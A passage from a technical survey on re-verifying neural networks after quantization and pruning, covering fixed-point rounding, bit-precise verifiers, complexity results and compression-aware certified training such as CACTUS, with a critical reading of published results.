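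### Computing in fixed point

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the dependence on order. It stores every number as a whole number of equal steps, for example steps of 2⁻¹⁶. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order makes no difference as long as the total fits into the available bits. Rounding happens only when the program shortens a product, and each rounding error is at most half a step. A sum of 1,000 rounded products is therefore off by at most 1,000 × 2⁻¹⁷, or about 0.008, on any machine that follows the same rules. Szász and colleagues cite work by Lohar and colleagues (2023) on fixed-point networks with bounded error.

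But fixed-point arithmetic requires the programmer to know in advance how large every intermediate value can become, because fixed-point numbers have a much narrower range than floating-point ones. Converting a trained network to fixed point also rounds its weights, so the proof has to use the rounded weights.

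## Verifying a network again after quantization or pruning

A network's original certificate no longer applies after quantization or pruning, so the property has to be proved again for the network that will be deployed. Verification can fail because the compressed network lacks the property or because the verifier can't handle that network's arithmetic.

### How a finer grid can do more damage than a coarse one

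Suppose a network computes the score 0.26x₁ − 0.24x₂, both inputs lie in [0.95, 1], and the claim is that the score is always positive. The score is lowest at x₁ = 0.95 and x₂ = 1, where it equals 0.247 − 0.24 = 0.007, so the claim holds by only a small margin. The table shows the effect of rounding the two weights to different grids.

| Grid step | Weights after rounding | Lowest score | Always positive? |
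|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.26 and −0.24 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.3 and −0.2 | 0.085 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.25 and −0.25 | −0.0125 | No |
| 0.02 | 0.26 and −0.24 | 0.007 | Yes |

The coarsest grid moves each weight by 0.04, and both moves happen to raise the score. The grid with step 0.05 moves each weight by only 0.01, but both moves lower the score, which uses up the margin of 0.007. A finer binary grid can also fail where a coarser one holds. With one binary digit after the point, the weights become 0.5 and 0, and the claim holds. With two to five digits, they become 0.25 and −0.25, and the claim fails. With six or more digits, it holds again.

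A worst-case calculation shows when the direction of rounding stops mattering. A grid with step s moves each weight by at most s/2, so the lowest score is at least

0.95(0.26 − s/2) − (0.24 + s/2) = 0.007 − 0.975s.

This is positive for any s below about 0.0072. Eight binary digits give a step of 0.0039, so rounding to that grid or a finer binary one cannot make the claim false. With six or seven digits, the claim still holds, but only because of how these two weights happen to round.

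Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that robustness is not monotonic in the number of bits. They built a small network with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. The coarsest format they used represents all its weights exactly, so only the intermediate results change between formats. For the input 3/2 and input changes of up to 1, the network is robust with one or three binary digits after the point, but not with two. For the input 9/2 and changes of up to 2, it is robust with two digits, but not with one or three.

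That network drops the extra digits, but rounding to the nearest value has the same effect. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 with one, two and three binary digits, respectively. A proof at 10 bits therefore doesn't establish the property at 8 bits, or vice versa.

### How many proofs survive in practice

To see how often this matters, Giacobbe and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier for MNIST digits with 890 neurons, including 784 inputs, and rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits without retraining. For 300 test images, they checked whether a change of one or two brightness steps per pixel could alter the label. They used the verifier Reluplex for the network in real-number arithmetic and their own tool for each integer version. At least one check ran out of time on 56 images. Of the remaining 244, the real-number network was robust on 223 and not on 21. The table converts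 their percentages into numbers of images.

| Bits | Correct without perturbation | Robust | Robust in real numbers but not here | Robust here but not in real numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 61 | 8 |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 |

At 9 and 10 bits, the share of robust images is the same as in real-number arithmetic, but one image has lost robustness and another has gained it. A certificate applies to particular inputs, so comparing the totals is not enough, and each image has to be checked. Some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, which confirms that robustness in a trained network is not monotonic in the number of bits.

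Most of the proofs lost at 6 bits probably fail because the network misclassifies the unperturbed images, as it does for about 65 of the 244. An accuracy test would reveal those errors. It gives less warning at 8 bits, where seven proofs no longer hold but accuracy is only 2.5 percentage points below the original network's 94.7 percent.

Attacks can miss label-changing inputs, so testing with them can't fully replace a new proof. On the 7-bit network, a standard gradient-based attack found no such input for about a tenth of the images where the bit-precise tool had found one. Old counterexamples don't carry over reliably either, since about a fifth of the attacks that worked on the real-number network failed at 10 bits.

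The same paper has an example where the usual accuracy measure did not show that quantization had worsened a verified property. The network predicts students' mathematics scores from 0 to 100, and the property is the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students who differ only in gender. That difference was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 16 at 8 bits, 17 at 7 bits and 22 at 6 bits. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points and did not rise steadily as the number of bits fell.

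Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues report a more reassuring result in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. They used a verifier that changes an image's pixels by fixed amounts, generates every combination of changes within a given total, and counts the image as robust if the network labels all these variants correctly. They then ran an 8-bit version of the network on the same variants. It was also robust on 98.63 to 99.69 percent of the images on which the original had been robust, depending on the dataset and the size of the changes.

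These figures come from testing the 8-bit network on variants generated for the original one. A different perturbation within the same distance might still fool it, so the true share could be lower. Giacobbe and colleagues checked the 8-bit network itself and got a corresponding figure of 216 of 223 images, or 96.9 percent. Their network also lost more accuracy in rounding than those of Duncan and colleagues, who report a drop of 0.03 percent on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible, but neither reliably predicts the result for another network, and certified accuracy can collapse in int8 if training did not account for rounding.

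Why do most proofs survive while a few fail? A claim can fail only if rounding shifts the output by more than the claim's margin, so the claims at risk are those that were nearly false to begin with. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example with a network that computes

ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂),

where the output must be at least 2.7. For x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498 the exact output is 2.745, which leaves a margin of 0.045. In a format with six binary digits after the point, the output is about 2.69 and the claim fails.

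The four weights are whole numbers, so the conversion doesn't change them. But it truncates the inputs to multiples of 1/64, giving 47/64 and 31/64, which accounts for the lower output. The verdict depends on the rounding method as well as the number of bits. If the program had rounded to the nearest multiple instead, the inputs would have become 48/64 and 32/64, the output would have been 2.75, and the claim would have held.

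The failures that Duncan and colleagues found fit this explanation. Whenever an image lost its robustness, the 8-bit network mislabelled just one of its variants.

### Proving claims about integer arithmetic

If the device stores the weights at low precision but converts them back and computes in floating point, the result is an ordinary network with different weights, so the usual verifiers apply. They still need the allowance for floating-point rounding described in the previous section. If the device also computes in integers, the verifier has to model integer arithmetic.

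A neuron in such a network multiplies whole-number inputs by whole-number weights and adds the products. It divides the sum by a power of two and drops the remainder, which a chip can do by only shifting the bits to the right. Then it adds a constant and clamps the result, replacing negative values with 0 and values above a fixed cap with the cap.

A ReLU has two straight pieces, but an integer-quantized neuron's output is a staircase, and each extra bit doubles the number of steps. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) explain in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that this makes the linear-programming methods behind many verifiers extremely inefficient.

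Giacobbe and colleagues instead used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. They represented every number as a bit vector, a fixed-length string of bits, and every operation as the processor would carry it out. The formula is true when the input lies in the allowed set, the network turns it into a certain output, and this output violates the claim. Any solution is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the claim.

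The solver's running time depends heavily on how the formula groups its additions. The device adds the products one after another. When the formula copied this order, the solver took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per check at 6 bits, and every check beyond 6 bits exceeded the 16-hour limit. Giacobbe and colleagues regrouped each sum by repeatedly splitting it into halves. This doesn't change the result, because integer addition is exact and the formula reserves enough bits to prevent overflow. The median at 6 bits fell to 18 minutes, and the solver could finish checks at every precision, although the median at 10 bits was nearly 9 hours. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

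Verification proved a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons robust on 99 percent of the tested images at 6 bits, but every check timed out at 7 bits or more.

Henzinger and colleagues made the formulas smaller. They first computed a range for every neuron and used it to replace values that cannot vary with constants. They then gave each remaining variable only as many bits as its range requires and removed redundant bit operations. Together these steps made verification up to a thousand times faster.

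Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, replaced the logical formula with an integer program, a set of linear inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. Rounding fits into this form quite naturally. A whole number y is the rounded value of z if

y − 1/2 ≤ z < y + 1/2.

Yes-or-no variables encode the clamping by recording whether the value is below the range, inside it or above it. The program needs at most four times as many constraints as the network has neurons, and a preliminary interval analysis removes some of them.

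QVIP was about a hundred times faster than the tool by Henzinger and colleagues and handled changes of up to 30 brightness steps. Its test networks had between 858 and 894 neurons and used 4 to 10 bits. They were produced by quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training. Their accuracy was similar at all precisions, but robustness could improve greatly with more bits, so this kind of training can preserve accuracy at low precision and still leave the network less robust.

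These exact tools can only handle networks far smaller than those that verifiers can handle in real-number arithmetic. The competition's traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly ±1, are much larger than the networks the exact tools can handle, but the winning tool proved none of the claims about them in 2026. It refuted most of the claims, which suggests that these networks are not very robust, so the result does not show how large a robust quantized network the tool could handle.

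Interval bound propagation also works for integers and takes much less computation, little more than two runs of the model. Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to the two ends of a range gives bounds on the result. If a value lies in [0.2, 0.8] before rounding to quarters, it lies in [0.25, 0.75] afterwards. The bounds may again be too wide to prove the claim.

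### Whether rounding makes the problem harder in theory

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, whereas the same problem in real-number arithmetic is NP-complete. In an NP problem, every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, "yes" means that a counterexample exists, and the evidence is the counterexample, which a computer can check by running the network once. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE are much harder than anything in NP.

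*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the hardness depends on two conditions, not on rounding itself. First, the claim must use bit-vector logic, which can address individual bits, for example by requiring two outputs to have the same last bit. Second, the problem must consist of an unrounded network and a separate instruction to run it at a given bit width. A width of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write down, but a single input number of that width has a million bits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the problem's description.

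Neither condition normally applies to a file that is ready to ship. Its weights already have a fixed width, and Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification is then NP-complete for both linear and bit-vector claims. For linear claims, such as local robustness, it stays NP-complete even if the width is a separate part of the problem. For bit-vector claims with a separate width, they show that it is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a constant number of bits. For floating-point formats in general, the exact difficulty is still open.

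The theory therefore gives no reason why verifying an int8 network must be fundamentally harder than verifying the original. But solvers can take much longer on one NP-complete problem than on another, and researchers have put far more work into solvers for real-number networks.

### What pruning does to provable robustness

Pruning voids a certificate, as rounding does, but it can make the next proof easier. A verifier does the most work on unstable neurons, whose range before the ReLU includes both negative and positive values. For example, suppose a neuron computes 0.6 + 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Its range is [−0.1, 1.3], so the verifier may have to examine an "on" case and an "off" case. Pruning the weight 0.2 shrinks the range to [0.1, 1.1], so the neuron is always on. In interval arithmetic, each weight widens the range in proportion to its size, so a network with fewer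 weights tends to have tighter bounds and fewer cases to search.

Deleting a weight also changes the output, which can make one property easier to prove and another false. In the score 0.26x₁ − 0.24x₂, the second weight is smaller in magnitude, so a method that removes the smallest weights deletes it first. When both inputs lie in [0.95, 1], the lowest score then rises from 0.007 to 0.247, which makes it much easier to prove that the score is positive. But suppose the score must also be negative when x₁ lies in [0, 0.05] and x₂ in [0.95, 1]. Before pruning, the score never exceeds −0.215 there. After pruning, it is 0.26x₁, which is never negative there, so the second property no longer holds.

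Li and colleagues reported in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) that pruning can increase the robustness a verifier can prove. Le and Cao studied how much pruning is best in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (2026). They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten on detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars. They removed between 10 and 80 percent of each network's convolutional weights, smallest first, and retrained the network until its accuracy was back above 99.4 percent on MNIST or 84 percent on the Mars images.

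α,β-CROWN, the competition's winning tool, had five minutes to prove that an image's label stays the same under perturbations of size ε. The table shows how many of 100 images it certified, as an average and standard deviation over ten networks.

| Weights removed | MNIST, ε = 0.006 | MNIST, ε = 0.008 | Mars, ε = 0.0003 | Mars, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 22.3 ± 20.5 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
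| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 11.8 ± 13.1 | 77.6 ± 7.4 | 36.5 ± 12.8 |
| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 25.1 ± 24.8 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 50% | 84.5 ± 13.2 | 19.7 ± 21.2 | 78.5 ± 3.9 | 33.9 ± 15.1 |
| 70% | 65.9 ± 20.3 | 10.8 ± 14.0 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 2.1 ± 4.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best ratio is 40 to 50 percent for MNIST and 70 to 80 percent for the Mars images. Their abstract mentions up to 90 percent for Mars, but they tested no ratio above 80. The MNIST gains are weak evidence, because networks that differ only in their random seed vary by 13 to 22 images, far more than an improvement of three. The loss at 80 percent, about 30 images at ε = 0.006, is much harder to attribute to chance.

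On the Mars images, heavy pruning seems to help slightly at the smallest ε but not at the largest. These perturbations are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step, so any two different 8-bit images differ by more than that.

The counts don't show whether pruning made the networks more robust or left them equally robust but easier to verify within five minutes. Either is enough for someone who needs a certificate. But no certificates carried over from the original networks, because the networks were retrained after pruning and the verifier had to check each one from scratch.

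### Compress, freeze, then verify

An engineer should therefore finish compressing the network before running the verifier. Compression includes choosing the scale factors that turn real numbers into integers and any retraining after pruning, since doing either later produces a different network.

The engineer should then freeze the result and record a hash of the weight file, along with the number of bits in each layer, the position of the binary point, the rounding rule and what happens on overflow. In the example from Sena and colleagues, changing the rounding rule would reverse the verdict without altering any weights.

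The verifier then has to load the frozen file and use the same arithmetic. It should check every claim again, including those that failed for the original network, because some of them may now hold. If a check runs out of time, that input has no certificate, even if it was verified before compression.

If too many claims fail, the engineer can change the compression and verify again. Coarser formats are worth trying as well as finer ones. Trying many versions and shipping one that passes does not weaken the proof, because a sound proof about one version is valid however many others failed. This is not true of test scores, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

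Duncan and colleagues point out that verifying a network again isn't always feasible, because some devices quantize the network while it is running and some owners lack the computing power. If the device can only choose among a few formats, the developer can verify each one in advance and block the rest. Otherwise, verification has to rely more on the old proof, for instance by using QEBVerif, which bounds how far the quantized network's outputs can differ from the original's.

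## Training a network so that its compressed versions can be certified

The training methods described so far make a single network easier to verify but do not prepare it for compression, so a verifier that succeeds on the original network may fail on its int8 version. A developer who plans to compress the network can include compressed versions in the training. Xu and Singh do this with CACTUS (Compression Aware Certified Training Using network Sets).

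### Training several versions together

Let K again be a family of compression methods, including the one that changes nothing, and let c(θ) be the weights that method c produces. Xu and Singh look for weights θ that minimise

(1/|K|) · Σ E[max L(x′, y; c(θ))], summed over every c in K.

Here |K| is the number of methods, L is the loss on one input, max is over inputs x′ within ε of x, and E is the average over the training examples. Ideally, K would include the best compressed network at every compression ratio, but there are far too many candidates to search, so in practice K contains the full network and one or a few compressed ones. Because the formula averages over K, one version can do badly if the others do well enough. This makes it a weaker requirement than P(c(θ)) for every c in K.

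Finding the worst input exactly would take too long during training, so each version contributes

λ · L_std + (1 − λ) · L_cert

instead. L_std is the ordinary loss at the unperturbed input. L_cert comes from SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022. It is one of the certified training methods that bound the loss only on a small box around an adversarial example, so a low L_cert doesn't prove anything by itself.

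When training for pruning, the program does the following for each batch of examples:

1. Pick a pruning ratio at random between 25 and 75 percent and remove the smallest weights of the current network.
2. Compute both loss terms for the full network and for the pruned one.
3. Average the results and update θ.

The program must repeat the first step for every batch because training can change which weights are smallest. Suppose pruning removes whichever weight is smaller in absolute value from the previous section's score, 0.26x₁ − 0.24x₂. At first it removes the second weight. If an update lowers the first weight to 0.23, pruning would remove that one instead. A program that kept the old mask would then be preparing the network for a different pruned version from the one that will be deployed.

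One pruned version per batch seems to be enough. Using five fixed pruning ratios per batch increased training time from 416 to 1,124 minutes and certified accuracy at 70 percent pruning from 32.46 to 32.51 percent.

### Replacing rounding with the worst small change

Pruning leaves the surviving weights as they are, so the program can calculate how changing them would affect the loss. Rounding prevents this because a small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value, and therefore the loss, the same. On a grid with step 0.05, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.261 both become 0.25. The gradient is then zero and can't be used to decide which way to move the weight.

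Xu and Singh avoid the problem with adversarial weight perturbation, a technique that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Instead of rounding the weights, the program searches for the change Δ\* that maximises

L_std(θ + Δ) + L_cert(θ + Δ), with |Δᵢ| ≤ η for every weight i,

and then updates θ to lower the loss at θ + Δ\*. In the example, the worst change turns the weights into 0.26 − η and −0.24 − η, and with both inputs in [0.95, 1] the lowest score falls to 0.007 − 1.95η. Training against this change favours weights with a larger margin. The score 0.4x₁ − 0.2x₂, for instance, never falls below 0.18 on the same inputs, and it stays positive after rounding to any grid with a step below about 0.18.

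Theorem 4.1 in the paper shows that if the grid step is small enough, the loss at θ + Δ\* is at least as high as the loss of the rounded network. The main text requires a step of at most η, but the proof in the appendix works for a step of up to 2η. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, so the rounded weights lie in the box that the search covers, where θ + Δ\* has the highest loss.

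The argument requires the true maximum, but training only approximates it with a gradient-based search. Suppose the highest loss in the box is 1.0 and the rounded network has a loss of 0.8. If the search stops at a point where the loss is 0.6, the inequality fails, and lowering the loss at that point may do little to reduce the rounded network's loss. Even an exact search would only bound the loss on training examples, so it would not certify any test image. The theorem also doesn't cover the rounding of intermediate results.

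### Results in 16 and 8 bits

Xu and Singh trained a seven-layer convolutional network with SABR alone and with CACTUS, using η = 0.25, and converted both versions to fp16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and to int8. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, measured with α,β-CROWN.

| Test | SABR, uncompressed | SABR, fp16 | SABR, int8 | CACTUS, uncompressed | CACTUS, fp16 | CACTUS, int8 |
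|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.22 | 81.12 | 56.14 | 98.16 | 97.33 | 95.62 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.40 | 74.28 | 15.23 | 92.89 | 92.55 | 92.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 62.83 | 31.25 | 17.86 | 60.73 | 58.27 | 58.33 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 35.13 | 12.11 | 1.12 | 32.65 | 31.89 | 28.81 |

The int8 figures come from running the verifier on the int8 networks, rather than from reusing the uncompressed networks' certificates. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at least 3.84 percent of the images lost their certificate in the conversion, and the share may be larger if other images gained one. CACTUS keeps the compressed network certifiable, but the developer still has to certify it. The developer also has to check that the proof matches the device's arithmetic, because the paper does not specify whether its int8 networks also round intermediate results.

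The drawbacks before compression are modest. At full precision, CACTUS has 0.51 points less certified accuracy than SABR on MNIST at 0.3 and 2.48 points less on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The largest drop in standard accuracy is on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 79.21 percent with SABR to 75.78 percent with CACTUS. CACTUS training for quantization took 365 minutes, compared with 296 for SABR.

The radius η controls the trade-off, as the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show.

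| η | Uncompressed | fp16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.27 | 28.45 | 16.72 |
| 0.25 | 32.65 | 31.89 | 28.81 |
| 0.5 | 28.50 | 28.14 | 27.86 |
| 1 | 15.42 | 16.72 | 15.89 |

With a larger η, rounding has less effect, but certified accuracy is lower even before compression. At η = 1, the uncompressed network's standard accuracy is only 21.25 percent.

### Why the size of the advantage is uncertain

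SABR's results in fp16 are hard to believe. Converting a weight to fp16 changes it by at most about 0.05 percent, unless the weight is extremely small. Yet on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the conversion halved certified accuracy and lowered standard accuracy from 79.21 to 67.18 percent. In int8, which is much coarser, standard accuracy was slightly higher, at 68.28 percent. Accuracy doesn't have to fall steadily as precision decreases, but rounding alone is unlikely to explain the 12-point loss in fp16.

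Xu and Singh do not explain the drop in the main text or the appendix, and no later version of the paper seems to exist. The conversion may have gone wrong, for example in the batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel with stored statistics that fp16 might not represent accurately. If the verifier ran in 16 bits, its bounds could have become too loose, but that wouldn't have affected standard accuracy.

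Their other experiments also make it doubtful that weight perturbation accounts for the whole gap. A CACTUS network trained only for pruning, without weight perturbation, still had a certified accuracy of 21.64 percent in int8 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is about three quarters of the way from SABR's 1.12 percent to the 28.81 percent of the network trained for quantization.

The result for η = 0.1 is also puzzling. Rounding to an int8 grid, which has 256 levels, can move a weight by 0.1 only if the weights span a range of about 51 or more. Weights in such a network normally span a far smaller range, so the rounded weights should lie well inside the box, yet certified accuracy fell by more than half. Perhaps the search missed the harmful changes, or rounding intermediate results caused the damage. It is also possible that the program measures η relative to the size of the weights, since changing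 every weight by 0.25 would ruin most networks.

In the appendix's experiments, however, SABR-trained networks keep most of their certified accuracy in int8. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a larger network, ResNet-18, trained with SABR had a certified accuracy of 45.32 percent in fp16 and 41.23 percent in int8. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, int8 lowered SABR's certified accuracy from 18.67 to 16.45 percent and that of CACTUS from 18.23 to 17.34 percent, leaving CACTUS ahead by only 0.89 points.

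These figures may not be reliable either. The appendix gives the same standard and certified accuracy, 32.45 and 18.67 percent, for an uncompressed SABR network on TinyImageNet and for one on CIFAR-10 with 90 percent of its weights removed. Another appendix table lists the main text's scores for the half-pruned SABR network as those of the unpruned one. These could be copying errors.

An independent test would not be difficult. *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* is a public collection of 145 certifiably trained networks with their reported accuracies, and anyone could convert some of them to fp16 and int8 and verify them again. Until someone does, it is only plausible that a certifiably trained network can lose many of its proofs through rounding and that training against weight changes helps. The fall from 93 to 15 percent is not a reliable estimate for other networks.

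### Pruning and the claim of one exception

Xu and Singh compare CACTUS with two earlier pruning methods that account for robustness. In *HYDRA* (2020), Vikash Sehwag and colleagues give every weight an importance score and use only the k weights with the highest scores. They adjust the scores to lower an adversarial or certified training loss, so a small weight can be kept if robustness depends on it. The scores start proportional to the weights, because training from random scores was slow and converged poorly at high pruning ratios.

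Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, try to reduce the number of unstable neurons, which cost a verifier the most work. If a neuron's value before the ReLU ranges from l to u, they measure its instability as −l·u. A range of [−0.7, 0.7] gives 0.49. The range [−0.1, 1.3] is just as wide but almost entirely positive, and it gives 0.13. Their training penalty, NRSLoss, is

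−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²),

where γ is the factor by which batch normalization scales the neuron's channel. Since a large γ indicates an important channel, the penalty puts less pressure on unstable neurons there.

After each round of training, Li and colleagues remove a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their starting values and train again. Sixteen rounds leave about 3 percent of the weights. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best network in the series kept 21 percent of its weights and had a certified accuracy of 51.2 percent, against 43.0 percent for the unpruned one. Removing the smallest weights without the penalty reached 50.1 percent, so most of the gain came from pruning and retraining. The gains may be slightly overstated, because they verified every network in the series on the same 200 images and reported the best.

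The next table shows the certified accuracies Xu and Singh report for all four methods. They pruned the SABR and CACTUS networks by removing either whole filters or individual weights, although they had trained CACTUS with a third pruning method.

| Test and share removed | SABR, filters | SABR, weights | CACTUS, filters | CACTUS, weights | HYDRA | NRSLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, 50% | 95.09 | 93.88 | 97.16 | 95.39 | 97.21 | 97.82 |
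| MNIST, 0.1, 70% | 95.73 | 87.68 | 96.02 | 95.61 | 95.14 | 96.21 |
| MNIST, 0.3, 50% | 87.14 | 85.52 | 93.15 | 92.52 | 91.76 | 90.25 |
| MNIST, 0.3, 70% | 86.61 | 80.35 | 91.87 | 90.26 | 88.25 | 90.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, 50% | 56.87 | 58.08 | 62.57 | 63.16 | 62.16 | 61.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, 70% | 54.92 | 57.27 | 61.63 | 64.74 | 61.29 | 61.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 50% | 33.62 | 34.52 | 34.25 | 34.74 | 31.27 | 30.48 |
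| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 70% | 22.38 | 31.73 | 30.41 | 32.46 | 26.31 | 30.56 |

In the paper's own table, HYDRA and NRSLoss both have higher certified accuracy than CACTUS on MNIST at 0.1 with 50 percent removed. This contradicts the paper's claim that CACTUS has the best standard and certified accuracy in every pruned case except MNIST at 0.1 with 70 percent removed. If each pruning method counts separately, NRSLoss beats 7 of the 16 CACTUS results.

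The earlier methods, HYDRA and NRSLoss, also seem to have started at a disadvantage. Xu and Singh say they applied both to SABR networks, but before any pruning, HYDRA has a certified accuracy of 29.12 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and NRSLoss 30.44, well below SABR's 35.13. NRSLoss then lost no certified accuracy when 70 percent of the network was pruned, while CACTUS fell from 34.76 to 32.46 or 30.41 percent. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) found in *CTBench* that comparisons of certified training methods often use poorly tuned settings, and that could be the case here.

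Some differences between SABR and CACTUS are too small to interpret. When Xu and Singh removed 70 percent of the individual weights on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CACTUS led by 0.73 points, but the results of both methods varied by more than one point over three training runs. CACTUS's 8-point lead after removing filters is more convincing. For MNIST at 0.1 with 70 percent of the filters removed, the table gives SABR a certified accuracy of 95.73 percent and a standard accuracy of 94.85 percent, which is impossible because every certified image must also be correctly classified.

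CACTUS has a practical advantage that these numbers don't show, because a developer can train a network once and then prune it to different levels without retraining, whereas HYDRA and NRSLoss require a separate network for each level. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He, 2026) perturbs the pruning mask, rather than the weights, during training. It reports up to 42 percent higher certified robustness than strong baselines, with about the same accuracy as the unpruned networks.

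### Preparing for one number format

If the developer already knows the format, training can use its exact arithmetic. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) compute interval bounds with rounded 8-bit weights and the integer operations the device will perform. Because rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, they compute the gradient as if rounding had no effect. If a weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.25, the program uses 0.25 to compute the bounds but applies the update to 0.26.

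For changes of up to four brightness steps per pixel, certified accuracy was 95.6 percent on MNIST and 59.8 percent on Fashion MNIST, compared with 53 and 36 percent in earlier work on smaller networks. Most of the improvement came from training. Letting the verifier also split the input set and bound each part again only reduced the share of undecided images on MNIST from 3.51 to 3.47 percent. Unlike the CACTUS results, these proofs explicitly account for the integer arithmetic, but they apply to a single fixed format.

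On CIFAR-10, the method either had low accuracy or produced no proofs. One setting gave 83.1 percent standard accuracy but no certified images. Another gave 30.0 percent standard accuracy and 22.4 percent certified accuracy for four brightness steps. Lechner and colleagues attribute the problem to the limited range of 8-bit numbers. The intervals widen from layer to layer until their ends reach the smallest and largest values the format allows. The bounds then stop responding to small changes in the weights, and training stalls.

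Xu and Singh's own version of this method did much better on CIFAR-10. In int8, its certified accuracy was 56.90 percent at 2/255, only 1.43 points below CACTUS, and 20.75 percent at 8/255, compared with 28.81 percent for CACTUS. They used a different network, so their figures can't be compared directly with the original ones.

A developer can also make a network easier to verify without targeting compression. In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) replace some ReLUs with straight-line functions. A verifier can handle a straight line exactly, so these neurons no longer loosen the bounds. Han and Kim choose unstable neurons with wide ranges and strong connections to the next layer, because these loosen the bounds most, and then continue with adversarial training.

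In Han and Kim's largest network, which has 17 million weights, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 0.2 to 51.4 percent, while standard accuracy fell from 89.56 to 68.86 percent. To get this result, they also removed 30 percent of the smallest weights and added a penalty for unstable neurons. They did not test any quantized versions, so the certified accuracy applies only to the unquantized network.

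### Preparing for a range of formats

CACTUS trains one set of weights for several formats, but training for quantization does not fully prepare a network for pruning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained for quantization had a certified accuracy of 27.94 percent after 70 percent pruning, compared with 32.46 percent for the one trained for pruning. Training for both gave 31.20 percent after pruning and 27.51 percent in int8. Xu and Singh do not report results for a network that was pruned and then quantized, though a small device might well need both.

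*Robust Training of Neural Networks at Arbitrary Precision and Sparsity* (Ye, 2026) uses one training method for both quantization and pruning, treating pruning as a form of rounding that turns small values into zero. The method can train networks with one-bit weights and activations. "Robust" in the title means that training remains stable at low precision, not that a verifier has proved anything about perturbed inputs.

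Of these methods, only the one in *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for a whole range of formats at once. It bounds the largest possible difference between the original network and any version whose rounding errors stay within a chosen limit. The bound covers rounding of the inputs, weights and intermediate results.

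Both factors in a product can then vary. If rounding can move a weight of 2 and an input of 0.5 by up to 0.1 each, their product can be anywhere between 1.9 × 0.4 = 0.76 and 2.1 × 0.6 = 1.26. Dang and colleagues first express the search for the worst case as an optimisation problem with such products. For training, they replace this problem with interval bounds, which are faster to compute. A developer with such a bound can later choose any format whose rounding errors stay within the limit, without another proof.

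The bound limits how far rounding can move the outputs for the inputs in a finite dataset. It can guarantee a minimum accuracy on those inputs for every permitted format. It does not show that an image's label stays the same under every perturbation of size ε, which the certified accuracies of CACTUS measure.

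## Reusing an old proof for changed weights

A developer who verifies a changed network from scratch discards the verifier's work on the original. If the two networks behave almost alike, the developer can often reuse some of that work, either by proving that the outputs have changed by less than the old proof's margin or by starting the new proof from the old one's intermediate results.

### Subtracting the change from the margin

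Suppose the old proof shows that the right class beats every other class by at least m for every input in the region D(x\*). If each output of the new network differs from the old one by at most e on those inputs, the right score can fall by e and a competing score can rise by e. The new margin is therefore at least

m − 2e,

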